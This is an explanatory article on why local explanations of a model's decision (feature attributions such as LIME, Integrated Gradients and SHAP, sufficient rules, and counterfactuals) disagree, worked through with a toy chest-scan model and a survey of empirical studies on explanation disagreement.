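# When local explanations of a model's decision disagree, and which to trust for oversight

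## What does each kind of explanation say about a decision?

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why a bank's model turned down an applicant or why a hospital's model flagged a scan. Explainable AI, the field that studies these explanations, grew because many of the most accurate models are too complex to understand by reading them. Three kinds of explanation are common. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. A sufficient rule identifies parts of the input that together guarantee the output, whatever the rest of the input is. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, usually as close to the original as possible, for which the model gives a different output. People use all three to explain the same decisions, but the three often point to different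 parts of the input, so deciding which to trust requires first knowing what each one means.

### The model, the overseer and the scan

For the purposes of explanation, a model is a function that takes a set of features and returns a class or a number. A feature is one part of the input that an explanation can refer to, such as an income, a word or a region of an image. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) defines an explanation problem as the model, one input and the model's output for that input. Every method below also compares the input with a set of other inputs, called the reference distribution (many authors write "background" or "baseline").

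Here, the reader of an explanation is an overseer, meaning a person or body that must judge whether a model's decisions rest on acceptable grounds, such as an auditor, a clinician, a regulator or a safety team. Much of an overseer's worry is about spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but have no proper bearing on the task. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. Its 94% accuracy on messages held back from training gave no sign that one of the words it relied on was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

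An explanation helps with such a problem only if it is faithful, that is, if it accurately represents what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues settle for local faithfulness, which requires the explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input. They point out that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. For example, a doctor may find an explanation that mentions a shadow on the lung very convincing even if the model ignored the shadow.

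A small invented model makes all of this easy to check by hand. It reads three yes-or-no features of a chest scan and the record attached to it: whether the lung shows an opacity, whether the patient has a fever, and whether the image carries a particular hospital's tag. It flags the scan for urgent review if

(opacity AND fever) OR tag.

Suppose the hospital treats mostly very ill patients, so its tag predicted illness well in the training data. The tag is then a spurious feature. The patient has an opacity and a fever, the image carries the tag, and the model flags the scan. Suppose also that each of the three features is present half the time in the reference distribution, independently of the others, so all eight combinations are equally likely.

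### Necessity and sufficiency

All the methods use two ideas from logic, necessity and sufficiency. A feature is necessary for an output if changing only that feature changes the output. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them keeps the output the same however the other features change. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) takes both ideas from the study of causation, where a necessary cause is called a "but-for" cause because the outcome would have been different without it.

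For the scan, the tag is sufficient because the model flags every image that carries it. The tag is not necessary, because without it the model would still flag the scan based on the opacity and fever. Opacity and fever are sufficient together, but neither is sufficient alone, and no single feature is necessary. A decision is overdetermined when, as here, two or more separate sets of features would each have been enough to produce it.

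These definitions seldom apply so cleanly to real models, so researchers turn them into proportions. A feature's degree of sufficiency is the share of reference inputs with that feature fixed for which the output stays the same. If the opacity in the scan is fixed and the other two features vary, three of the four combinations produce a flag, so opacity is sufficient to degree 3/4, compared with 1 for the tag.

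Necessity is easier to misread, because the word has two numerical definitions. Mothilal and Tan's version for counterfactuals measures how often the output changes when only that feature changes, which for the tag on this scan is never. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines the probability of necessity as the share of cases with the given output in which the feature is present. The model flags five of the eight combinations, and four of those five carry the tag, which gives 4/5. The tag's necessity is therefore 0 under the first definition and 0.8 under the second, so an overseer who receives a "necessity score" should find out which definition was used.

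### Feature attributions: LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in their 2016 paper, replaces the model near one input with a much simpler one. It first describes the input in parts that a person can understand, such as words or patches of an image, each of them either present or absent. Then it makes many variants by removing parts at random, runs the model on every variant and records the outputs. Variants close to the original get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. Finally it fits a linear model to the weighted results, with a cap on how many parts may receive a coefficient. In symbols, for a model f and a simple model g, LIME looks for the g that minimises

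Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the variants z, π(z) is the weight for closeness and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the importance scores.

When the fit for the scan gives all eight combinations equal weight, each coefficient is the average output with the feature present minus the average with it absent. The tag's coefficient is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, and the coefficients for opacity and fever are each 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. These values depend heavily on the weighting. If the neighbourhood shrinks to the scan and its three closest variants, each with one feature removed, the fitted surface is flat and every coefficient is zero, because the model flags all four.

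A second family of attributions uses gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as the feature moves by a tiny amount, and it takes little compute to obtain from a neural network. Gradient scores have a known flaw, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as the variable goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the variable is 2, the gradient is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero even though it alone raised the output.

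Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. The baseline x′ stands for the absence of information; for an image it might be a black picture. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

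The scan model works on yes-or-no features and has no gradient, but the expression tag + opacity × fever − tag × opacity × fever agrees with it on all eight combinations and is smooth in between. At the scan, where every feature is 1, all three gradients are zero, which is the same blind spot as before. Along the line from all zeros to the scan, where every feature equals α, the gradient for the tag is 1 − α², which averages 2/3, and the gradient for opacity is α − α², which averages 1/6. Fever also gets 1/6, and the three scores sum to 1.

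Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one of its type to treat interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument for uniqueness with four sets of axioms. For each set, Integrated Gradients is the only method in a stated class that satisfies the axioms.

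SHAP, the best known of the attribution methods, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members according to what each adds to every possible smaller team. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team and the model's output as the winnings. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and the others vary over the reference distribution. With d features in all, the SHAP score of feature i is

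φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. The bracket is the change in expected output from fixing feature i as well. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For the scan, five of the eight combinations produce a flag, so the expected output v is 5/8 with nothing fixed. Fixing only the opacity or only the fever raises v to 3/4. Fixing the tag, or the opacity and fever together, raises it to 1. The tag's score is then as follows.

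| Features already fixed | Expected output before | Expected output with tag fixed too | Gain | Weight | Weight × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 3/24 |
| opacity | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/24 |
| fever | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/24 |
| opacity, fever | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **5/24** |

Opacity adds 3/4 − 5/8 = 1/8 when it comes first, with weight 1/3, and 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 when it follows fever alone, with weight 1/6. It adds nothing once the tag is in place. Its score is therefore 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12, and fever's is the same by symmetry. The starting value plus the three scores is 5/8 + 5/24 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1, the model's actual output.

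Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy. They prove that, among attributions that add up in this way, only the Shapley formula also meets two further requirements: absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. With its usual weights, LIME violates some of these conditions. In the equal-weight fit above, the linear model's value for the scan is 3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 5/4, more than the model being explained can output. Lundberg and Lee also derived the weights that make a LIME-style regression yield SHAP scores, and a popular way to estimate the scores is based on this result. Exact calculation is rarely feasible because the number of sets S doubles with every added feature.

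Watson and colleagues give the clearest account of what SHAP scores measure for yes-or-no outputs. There v(S) is exactly the degree to which S is sufficient, so a feature's SHAP score is the average amount by which it raises the sufficiency of the features fixed before it. What is averaged depends on choices that the score doesn't show. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the main attribution methods back to such choices, including the reference and the rule for filling in the unfixed features. One can draw the missing values without regard to the fixed ones or conditionally on them, and the two procedures agree in general only if the features are independent. The scan's features are independent by design, so a single set of SHAP scores was enough.

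### Sufficient rules: Anchors and abductive explanations

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) explain decisions with rules instead of scores. An anchor is a set of conditions on the input under which the model almost always gives the same output. In one example, a model classifies sentences as positive or negative. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the words "not" and "bad". If those two words stay and the others are replaced with similar ones, the output is almost always still positive. A rule's precision is the share of such variants that leave the output unchanged, and a rule counts as an anchor only if its precision reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.95. Among rules that qualify, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of inputs to which the rule applies.

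The search in its basic form starts with an empty rule. At each step it tries adding each remaining condition, samples variants to estimate which addition gives the highest precision, and keeps that one, until the rule passes the threshold with high confidence. On the scan, the empty rule has a precision of 5/8. Adding opacity or fever would raise it to 3/4 and adding the tag would raise it to 1, so the search adds the tag and stops. The anchor is {tag}, with a coverage of 1/2. The rule {opacity, fever} is equally precise, with a coverage of 1/4, but the search never tests it.

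An anchor's guarantee holds only with high probability, and only for the distribution from which the method draws its variants. An abductive explanation carries a stronger guarantee because it is a sufficient rule that holds for every possible input. None of its features can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, compute such rules with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical or numerical constraints has a solution. They translate the model into constraints and start with all the input's features fixed. Then they release each feature in turn and use one solver call to check whether any input that matches the features still fixed gets a different output. If such an input exists, they fix the feature again; otherwise it stays released.

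The order of the features can decide the result, as the scan shows:

- Release the tag first. Opacity and fever still guarantee the flag, so the tag stays out. Releasing the opacity now would allow a scan with a fever and nothing else, which the model does not flag, so opacity has to remain, and so does fever. The explanation is {opacity, fever}.
- Release the opacity first. The tag guarantees the flag, so the opacity stays out, and then the fever goes for the same reason. The explanation is {tag}.

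Both are correct, and they are the only two. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, consider this lack of uniqueness a weakness of sufficient rules because one rule gives the reader too little information and the full set may be too large to take in. They add that an absolute guarantee often requires a rule with many features, and that requiring only a high probability keeps the rule shorter. Marques-Silva still prefers the guarantee for high-stakes uses, arguing that methods without one can mislead people.

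### Counterfactuals: from Wachter to DiCE

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, intended counterfactual explanations for the people affected by a decision. Their standard example is roughly that a bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have offered it if the income had been £45,000. Such a statement requires no understanding of how the model works internally. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, add that a counterfactual is always true to the model because it describes an output the model actually gives. LIME uses a linear approximation of the model, which isn't guaranteed to match the model's outputs.

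To find a counterfactual for an input x, Wachter and colleagues search for the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The first term pulls the model's output towards y′ and the second keeps x′ near the original. They raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target, and repeat the search from several random starting points. Their distance divides the change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation), then adds up the results. A large change to a feature that varies a lot therefore adds little to the distance, and the sum tends to favour solutions that change only a few features. Yes-or-no features need special handling. In an early run on law students' records, the search assigned fractional and even negative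 values to a variable that stood for race, so they held the variable at each permitted value in turn and kept the closest solution.

One counterfactual may be of little use to somebody who cannot make the change it describes. DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, therefore looks for a set of k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ at once, by minimising

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

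The first two terms resemble Wachter's. The third rewards variety. K is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, and its determinant shrinks towards zero as they become more alike. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Mothilal and colleagues chose a loss for the first term that falls to zero once the output is safely past the decision threshold, because pushing the output all the way to 0 or 1 would require larger changes than the person needs. For categorical features, the distance is the share that differ.

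For the scan, removing any one feature leaves the flag in place, but removing the tag and either the opacity or the fever clears it. These are the two closest counterfactuals, each at a distance of 2/3 on DiCE's measure, and Wachter's method could return either. DiCE with k = 2 would favour the pair over two copies of the same counterfactual, for which the determinant is 0. The two differ from each other in two of the three features, so their similarity is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 and the determinant is 1 − 9/25 = 16/25.

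The logical counterpart of a counterfactual is a contrastive set, a smallest set of features whose change can alter the output while all others stay fixed. The scan has two, {tag, opacity} and {tag, fever}. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, set out how such sets relate to abductive explanations. Every contrastive set shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation, because the output cannot change while all the features in an abductive explanation stay fixed. A feature is relevant to the decision if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, in which case it also occurs in at least one contrastive set. By this test, all three features of the scan are relevant.

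A complete list of either kind would thus let an overseer work out the other, but complete lists are hard to obtain. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual and sorts them into necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. Both are generally intractable to compute.

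### What one explanation would lead an overseer to believe

In practice, an overseer may well see the output of only one method. Suppose they see the table of SHAP scores. The tag has the highest score, 5/24, which is two and a half times that of either medical sign, so the overseer might naturally conclude that the model flagged this patient mainly because of where the image came from. An overseer who believed that would probably have the model withdrawn, or at least retrained without the tag.

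Suppose instead that the only output is one abductive explanation, and that the solver released the tag first. The overseer reads that opacity and fever guarantee the flag, whatever the values of the other features. The decision looks sound because the grounds are medical and the tag is not needed. If the solver had taken the features in another order, the overseer could have read that the tag alone guarantees the flag.

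An overseer who suspects the tag might run a counterfactual search that can change only the tag. The search finds nothing, because the model flags this patient with or without the tag. This doesn't show that the tag played no part, since the model will also flag a patient who has the tag but no opacity or fever.

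## How often do explanations of one decision disagree?

For the scan, LIME's equal-weight fit, Integrated Gradients and SHAP gave the tag quite different scores, but all three ranked it first. On models trained on real data, attribution methods often disagree about the ranking too. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) measured how much they disagree.

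Krishna and colleagues began by interviewing 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the results disagreed. The 84% is a share of interviewees, so it doesn't measure how often explanations of a decision conflict. The interviewees were also recruited through mailing lists on explainable machine learning, whose members probably notice conflicts more than most data scientists do.

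The interviews were more useful for learning what practitioners count as a disagreement. Most looked at the top five to ten features, and 84% called that set the most critical information they relied on. Many also cared about the direction in which a feature pushed the output (76%), the order of the top features (72%) and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score (64%). Nearly all (24 of 25) thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, which fits the tag's three scores.

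### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision, which depends on five features. A plus sign means the feature pushed the model towards approval, and a minus sign means it pushed the model towards refusal.

| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (+) | income (+) |
| 2 | debt (−) | debt (+) |
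| 3 | age (+) | job (+) |
| 4 | savings (+) | age (+) |
| 5 | job (+) | savings (+) |

Four of the measures use only the top k features, and here k is 4. The other two use the full ranking of the features the user selects, which here are all five.

| Measure | Definition | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that appears in both lists | 3/4 (income, debt, age) |
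| Rank agreement | Share that appears in both lists at the same rank | 2/4 (income, debt) |
| Sign agreement | Share that appears in both lists with the same sign | 2/4 (income, age) |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appears in both lists with the same rank and sign | 1/4 (income) |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the gap between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features | 1 − 36/120 = 0.7 |
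| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that come in the same order | 8/10 |

One pair of explanations therefore scores anywhere from 0.25 to 0.8. The gap can be wider if one method's list has an extra word at the top but otherwise keeps the same order as the other's. Every other word then moves down one place, so rank agreement is 0, although the two top-eleven lists share ten words.

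The measures also have different chance levels. With d features, two random rankings share on average k/d of their top k features and match exactly at 1/d of the ranks. Their pairwise rank agreement averages 1/2 and their rank correlation averages 0. A feature agreement of 0.7 could therefore be well above chance for a long text, which has many features, but no better than chance for a table with few columns.

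### Attribution methods on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP (the regression-based estimate of SHAP scores), run the model on altered inputs. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over points around the input. For methods that rely on random samples, they used either enough samples for the explanations to stabilize or well over the recommended number, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

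They used two tabular datasets. COMPAS has seven features, including age, race and number of prior offences, for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models had to predict whether a commercial tool had rated the defendant high risk. German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model and a small neural network on each dataset.

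*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) reports that on COMPAS, the top-five lists of different methods shared between 79% and 100% of their features. This is weak evidence of agreement, because there are only seven features and random lists would share 71% on average. The other measures showed more disagreement. For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants, which means that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high.

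The disagreement followed a pattern, however. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the two pairs was poor. Sarpong and Commey take cases like this as a reason to discount much of the reported disagreement. They argue that a plain gradient and a KernelSHAP score are different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. In their view, a conflict is informative only if both methods use the same reference and fill in missing features the same way. This is a fair criticism of using the counts to test the methods, but it is less help to an overseer who sees two different lists of "important" features and has to decide what to do.

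Agreement was lower on text. The model was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads words in order, and it sorted news sentences into four topics with about 91% accuracy. With k at 11, about a quarter of the average sentence, rank agreement was under 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random rankings of 44 words would reach about 0.02, so the methods did little better than chance at giving a word the same rank. Feature agreement was higher, at 0.61 between the plain gradient and gradient times input. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, compared with 0.113 for KernelSHAP.

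For images classified by ResNet-18, a standard model, agreement between explanations varied widely. When the features were whole regions of the image, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. When the features were single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how finely the image is divided. They may well be right, but the two comparisons also used different methods, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the division. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to images with regions removed, and with few regions to rank, they have few ways to differ.

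### Attributions against counterfactuals

All of those comparisons are between sets of scores. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues compared attributions with counterfactuals in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. They used 200 test cases from each of three datasets: Adult-Income (income prediction), LendingClub (loans) and German Credit. The attribution methods were LIME and SHAP, and the counterfactual methods were DiCE and their own version of Wachter's search.

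Their first experiment used counterfactual searches to test the features that LIME and SHAP had ranked highest. To test necessity, they let the search change only one top feature and recorded how often it found a counterfactual. To test sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, let everything else change, and recorded how far the success rate fell compared with a search free to change any feature. If a feature were sufficient for the output, the search should fail whenever that feature stayed fixed.

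On German Credit, no feature in the top three had a necessity above 50%, and most were below 30%. When the search could change all the features outside the top three together, it found counterfactuals almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero on German Credit and Adult-Income, because the search found counterfactuals just as well with the top feature fixed.

The comparison on necessity is lopsided because it sets one feature against 17, and a search that can change 17 features has far more ways to succeed. Necessity also mostly rose with a feature's rank, so the rankings were informative about it. The sufficiency result is harder to dismiss. An overseer who reads that a feature was "the most important" might expect the decision to stand as long as that feature stays the same, but on these two datasets the decision could usually be changed without changing that feature.

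Explanations are more likely to agree when a single feature dominates the model, as in LendingClub, the exception among the datasets. That feature is a loan grade the company assigns based on credit score and other factors. LIME gave it the highest score in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual. Sufficiency still stayed below 20% in the DiCE searches, but all the methods treated the grade as important.

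The second experiment scored each feature's importance as the share of counterfactuals that change it. In the scan example, the two closest counterfactuals each remove the tag and a different medical sign, so the tag scores 1 and each sign scores 1/2, the same order as SHAP. But on German Credit, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 no matter how many counterfactuals the researchers requested, and it sometimes turned negative as they requested more. In 98% of the test cases, DiCE's two most important features were the number of credits the person already had at the bank and the number of people they had to support, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average.

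Part of this comes from DiCE's design, which rewards variety. When asked for eight counterfactuals, it tends to change features that it could have left alone if asked for one. Wachter's method has no such reward, and its scores on German Credit were closer to those of LIME and SHAP. The correlations also use scores averaged over many cases, which can hide disagreements about individual decisions. The average scores from LIME and SHAP were strongly correlated on the two smaller datasets, but the researchers found significant differences in how the two methods ranked many features on individual inputs.

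The same paper includes a case much closer to what an overseer might face. A neural network predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit, using 222 features: 13 measurements from triage, 9 demographic details such as race and insurance status, and 200 yes-or-no entries for the patient's complaints. The triage measurements were the most important group according to DiCE's scores, the complaints according to LIME's, and the demographic details according to SHAP's. The correlation between LIME and SHAP was almost zero.

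An auditor with only LIME's output would probably have concluded that the model was fair, because the model seemed to rely on what was wrong with the patient. SHAP and DiCE would both have prompted questions about race and insurance. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues note that demographic details can be legitimate signals in health care, so none of these explanations settles whether the model was acceptable. SHAP's result also depends partly on how the researchers ranked ties. SHAP gave many complaints a score near zero, and the researchers gave tied features the lowest rank in the tie, which pushed the complaints further down.

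LIME's ranking did poorly on necessity here too. Changing its third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26% of cases, that third feature was the triage nurse's severity rating, which one would expect to matter a lot for admission.

### Disagreement within one kind of explanation

Explanations of one decision can disagree even when an overseer uses only one kind of explanation. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) ran ten counterfactual methods on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset with 14 features. One method found nothing. The other nine gave answers that are correct in the sense that the model would have granted the credit after the changes they proposed. SEDC changed only the bank-account feature, and DiCE changed only the one for other investments. WIT changed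 all 14, including the applicant's sex, so every feature in the data is part of at least one correct answer.

Brughmans and colleagues checked how typical this is. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets and explained 200 decisions per model with ten counterfactual methods plus Anchors and SHAP, producing 192,000 explanations. The six measures above fit counterfactuals badly because counterfactuals vary in length and don't rank features, so the researchers used two others. Feature exclusion is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out, and feature span is the share that at least one explanation includes.

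Across the ten counterfactual methods, exclusion averaged 99.6%, meaning that for nearly any feature and nearly any decision, at least one method gave a counterfactual that left the feature unchanged. A bank that wanted to keep race or sex out of its explanations could do so by choosing its method. The figure overstates how much the methods conflict, though. If all ten methods gave the same counterfactual, and it changed two of 20 features, exclusion would still be 90%.

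Feature span is the better evidence of conflict. It averaged 62% for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks, so for a typical decision a provider could attribute the result to any of more than half the features. The span depended heavily on each method's objective. Six of the ten methods search for counterfactuals that resemble real cases, and their combined span was 58% to 59%. The other four optimize only for closeness to the original input, and their combined span was 36% to 37%. The first group tends to change more features at once, which by itself widens the span. GeCo, one of the six, changed about 74% of all features in an average explanation.

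Methods with nearly the same aim could agree closely. WIT and one version of NICE both return actual cases from the training data, and under 5% of the features that either one changed were left unchanged by the other. DiCE and another version of NICE share the general aim of keeping changes small, but with the random forests, that version of NICE left unchanged 59% of the features that DiCE changed. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise reports that counterfactual methods can give widely different results, particularly when they optimise different measures of quality.

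The same is true of attribution methods on text. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of SHAP. DeepLIFT scores words by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a baseline. They explained 500 test examples from each of five datasets and measured agreement with Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs that two explanations rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so the loan example above would score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

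The average was 0.43 for an LSTM that reads text in both directions and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models). These averages exclude comparisons between a method and the SHAP approximation derived from it, which would have raised them. The drop was much larger for some pairs, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which scored 0.87 with the LSTM and 0.05 with DistilBERT on short film reviews.

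The two SHAP approximations had an average agreement of only 0.28 across both models. Sarpong and Commey's objection applies less here, because both methods are meant to estimate the same kind of score. Some of the disagreement between methods therefore probably comes from approximation rather than from a difference in what they are meant to measure. Even exact SHAP scores are open to dispute, because researchers have proposed corrected versions that can rank features differently.

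Neely and colleagues argue that low agreement doesn't prove the methods wrong. A ranking greatly simplifies the model's behaviour, and several rankings may be equally faithful to it. Kendall's tau also counts every pair of words equally. In a film review, two methods could agree on the three words that determine the model's prediction and still score poorly because they order dozens of unimportant words differently.

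### What drives the figures

Agreement scores depend heavily on whether ranks must match exactly or only approximately. Krishna and colleagues tried a softer form of rank agreement, in which each shared feature scores 1 − d/k, where d is the gap between its two ranks. This would raise the score in the loan example from 0.5 to 0.69, and it also raised agreement on COMPAS. The choice of correlation coefficient matters little. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), which extends their earlier study, reports similar results with Kendall's, Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients.

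The number of features matters less than one might expect. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven, but random rankings would also match less often with more features (5% of ranks against 14%). Krishna and colleagues then added two datasets, the larger with 128 features, and compared neural networks on all four using rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features. They saw no drastic change overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset. Across Brughmans and colleagues' 40 datasets, which have between 5 and 168 features, the number of features had almost no correlation with the span of the counterfactuals. The hospital model had the most features of all and some of the worst conflicts, but it differed from the income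 and credit models in the same study in too many other ways to attribute those conflicts to the number of features.

The evidence is better that complex models produce more disagreement, at least among attributions. Krishna and colleagues found that agreement for their neural networks was similar to or lower than agreement for logistic regression. Neely and colleagues found a much larger gap between the LSTM and DistilBERT, using the same datasets and methods for both. Brughmans and colleagues found almost no difference between random forests and neural networks, but neither is a simple model, so their result doesn't count against the trend.

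That trend would be worrying for oversight of current AI systems, which are much larger than DistilBERT, but few studies have tested them this way. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) studied models that summarise news articles and found a pairwise rank agreement of 0.54 between LIME and scores from the model's attention weights, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Agreement between attention and DeepLIFT was 0.75. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) still describe attribution methods as often contradictory, and propose dividing the inputs into regions where the methods agree more.

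One recent study, *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), does include a current language model. It had models decide whether two records describe the same thing, then explain their answers with both importance scores and counterfactuals. The two explanations overlapped more for Claude-4.6 than for some other models, whose highest-scoring features often weren't the ones the counterfactuals changed. In most settings, the overlap was lower when the features were single tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole fields of a record. Since the model wrote both explanations, a high overlap shows only that its account was consistent, not that it was faithful.

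### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also gave 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Thirteen were academic researchers and 12 worked in industry, and about half had taken part in the earlier interviews. Each saw five pairs for the neural network trained on COMPAS, chosen because the two explanations differed strongly. In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

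In 38% of the conflicts, participants answered "it depends" instead of choosing. They picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, but gradient times input in only 7%.

Participants' reasons for choosing an explanation had little to do with the model. A third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently its paper had appeared. Another 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tables. In 32% of cases, people chose the explanation that better matched their intuition about the defendant. Relying on intuition is risky for an overseer, because if a model relies on a spurious feature, a faithful explanation of it will look wrong. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. An overseer who rejects an explanation because it looks odd could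 miss that kind of warning.

Fourteen of the participants had met conflicting explanations in their own jobs. Half of these used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one that was easiest to implement, and 36% had no clear way of deciding. Only two people suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. Measures of faithfulness can also conflict.

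## Why can conflicting explanations all be true?

Two different lists of important features for the same decision are often both right, though an overseer who receives them will probably assume that at least one is wrong. Explanations of one decision can differ for five reasons. They may address different questions, compare the input with different reference distributions, or treat interactions between features differently. The same question may also have several equally good answers, and each method returns only one. Finally, a method may have estimated its answer badly. Only this last reason involves an error, and the other four would still produce disagreement if every calculation were exact.

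### Different questions

Many conflicts come from the difference between necessity and sufficiency. Watson and colleagues liken sufficiency to precision and necessity to recall, two standard ways to score a classifier. If someone guessed "flagged" whenever the tag was present, every guess would be right, so the tag's sufficiency is 1. Those guesses would catch 80% of the flagged cases, so its necessity is 0.8. The two scores can differ widely. Every chest scan shows ribs, so their necessity would be 1, but they don't help explain why the model flagged this scan.

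Watson and colleagues also show that rules and counterfactuals both describe sufficient conditions, but for different outputs. An anchor's precision measures how sufficient its features are for the output the model gave. A counterfactual is the smallest change sufficient for a different output. So "the tag is enough for a flag" is compatible with "removing the tag and the fever is enough to clear it."

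A feature's SHAP score is the average gain in sufficiency from adding that feature, so the features with the highest scores needn't form the most sufficient set. In tests on a credit model and a spam filter, Watson and colleagues compared SHAP's top features with sets chosen for sufficiency. Their sets were more sufficient on average at every size from one feature to nine. This is expected because their method searches for sufficient sets, but it is still a reason not to read a SHAP ranking as a rule for which features are enough to produce a decision.

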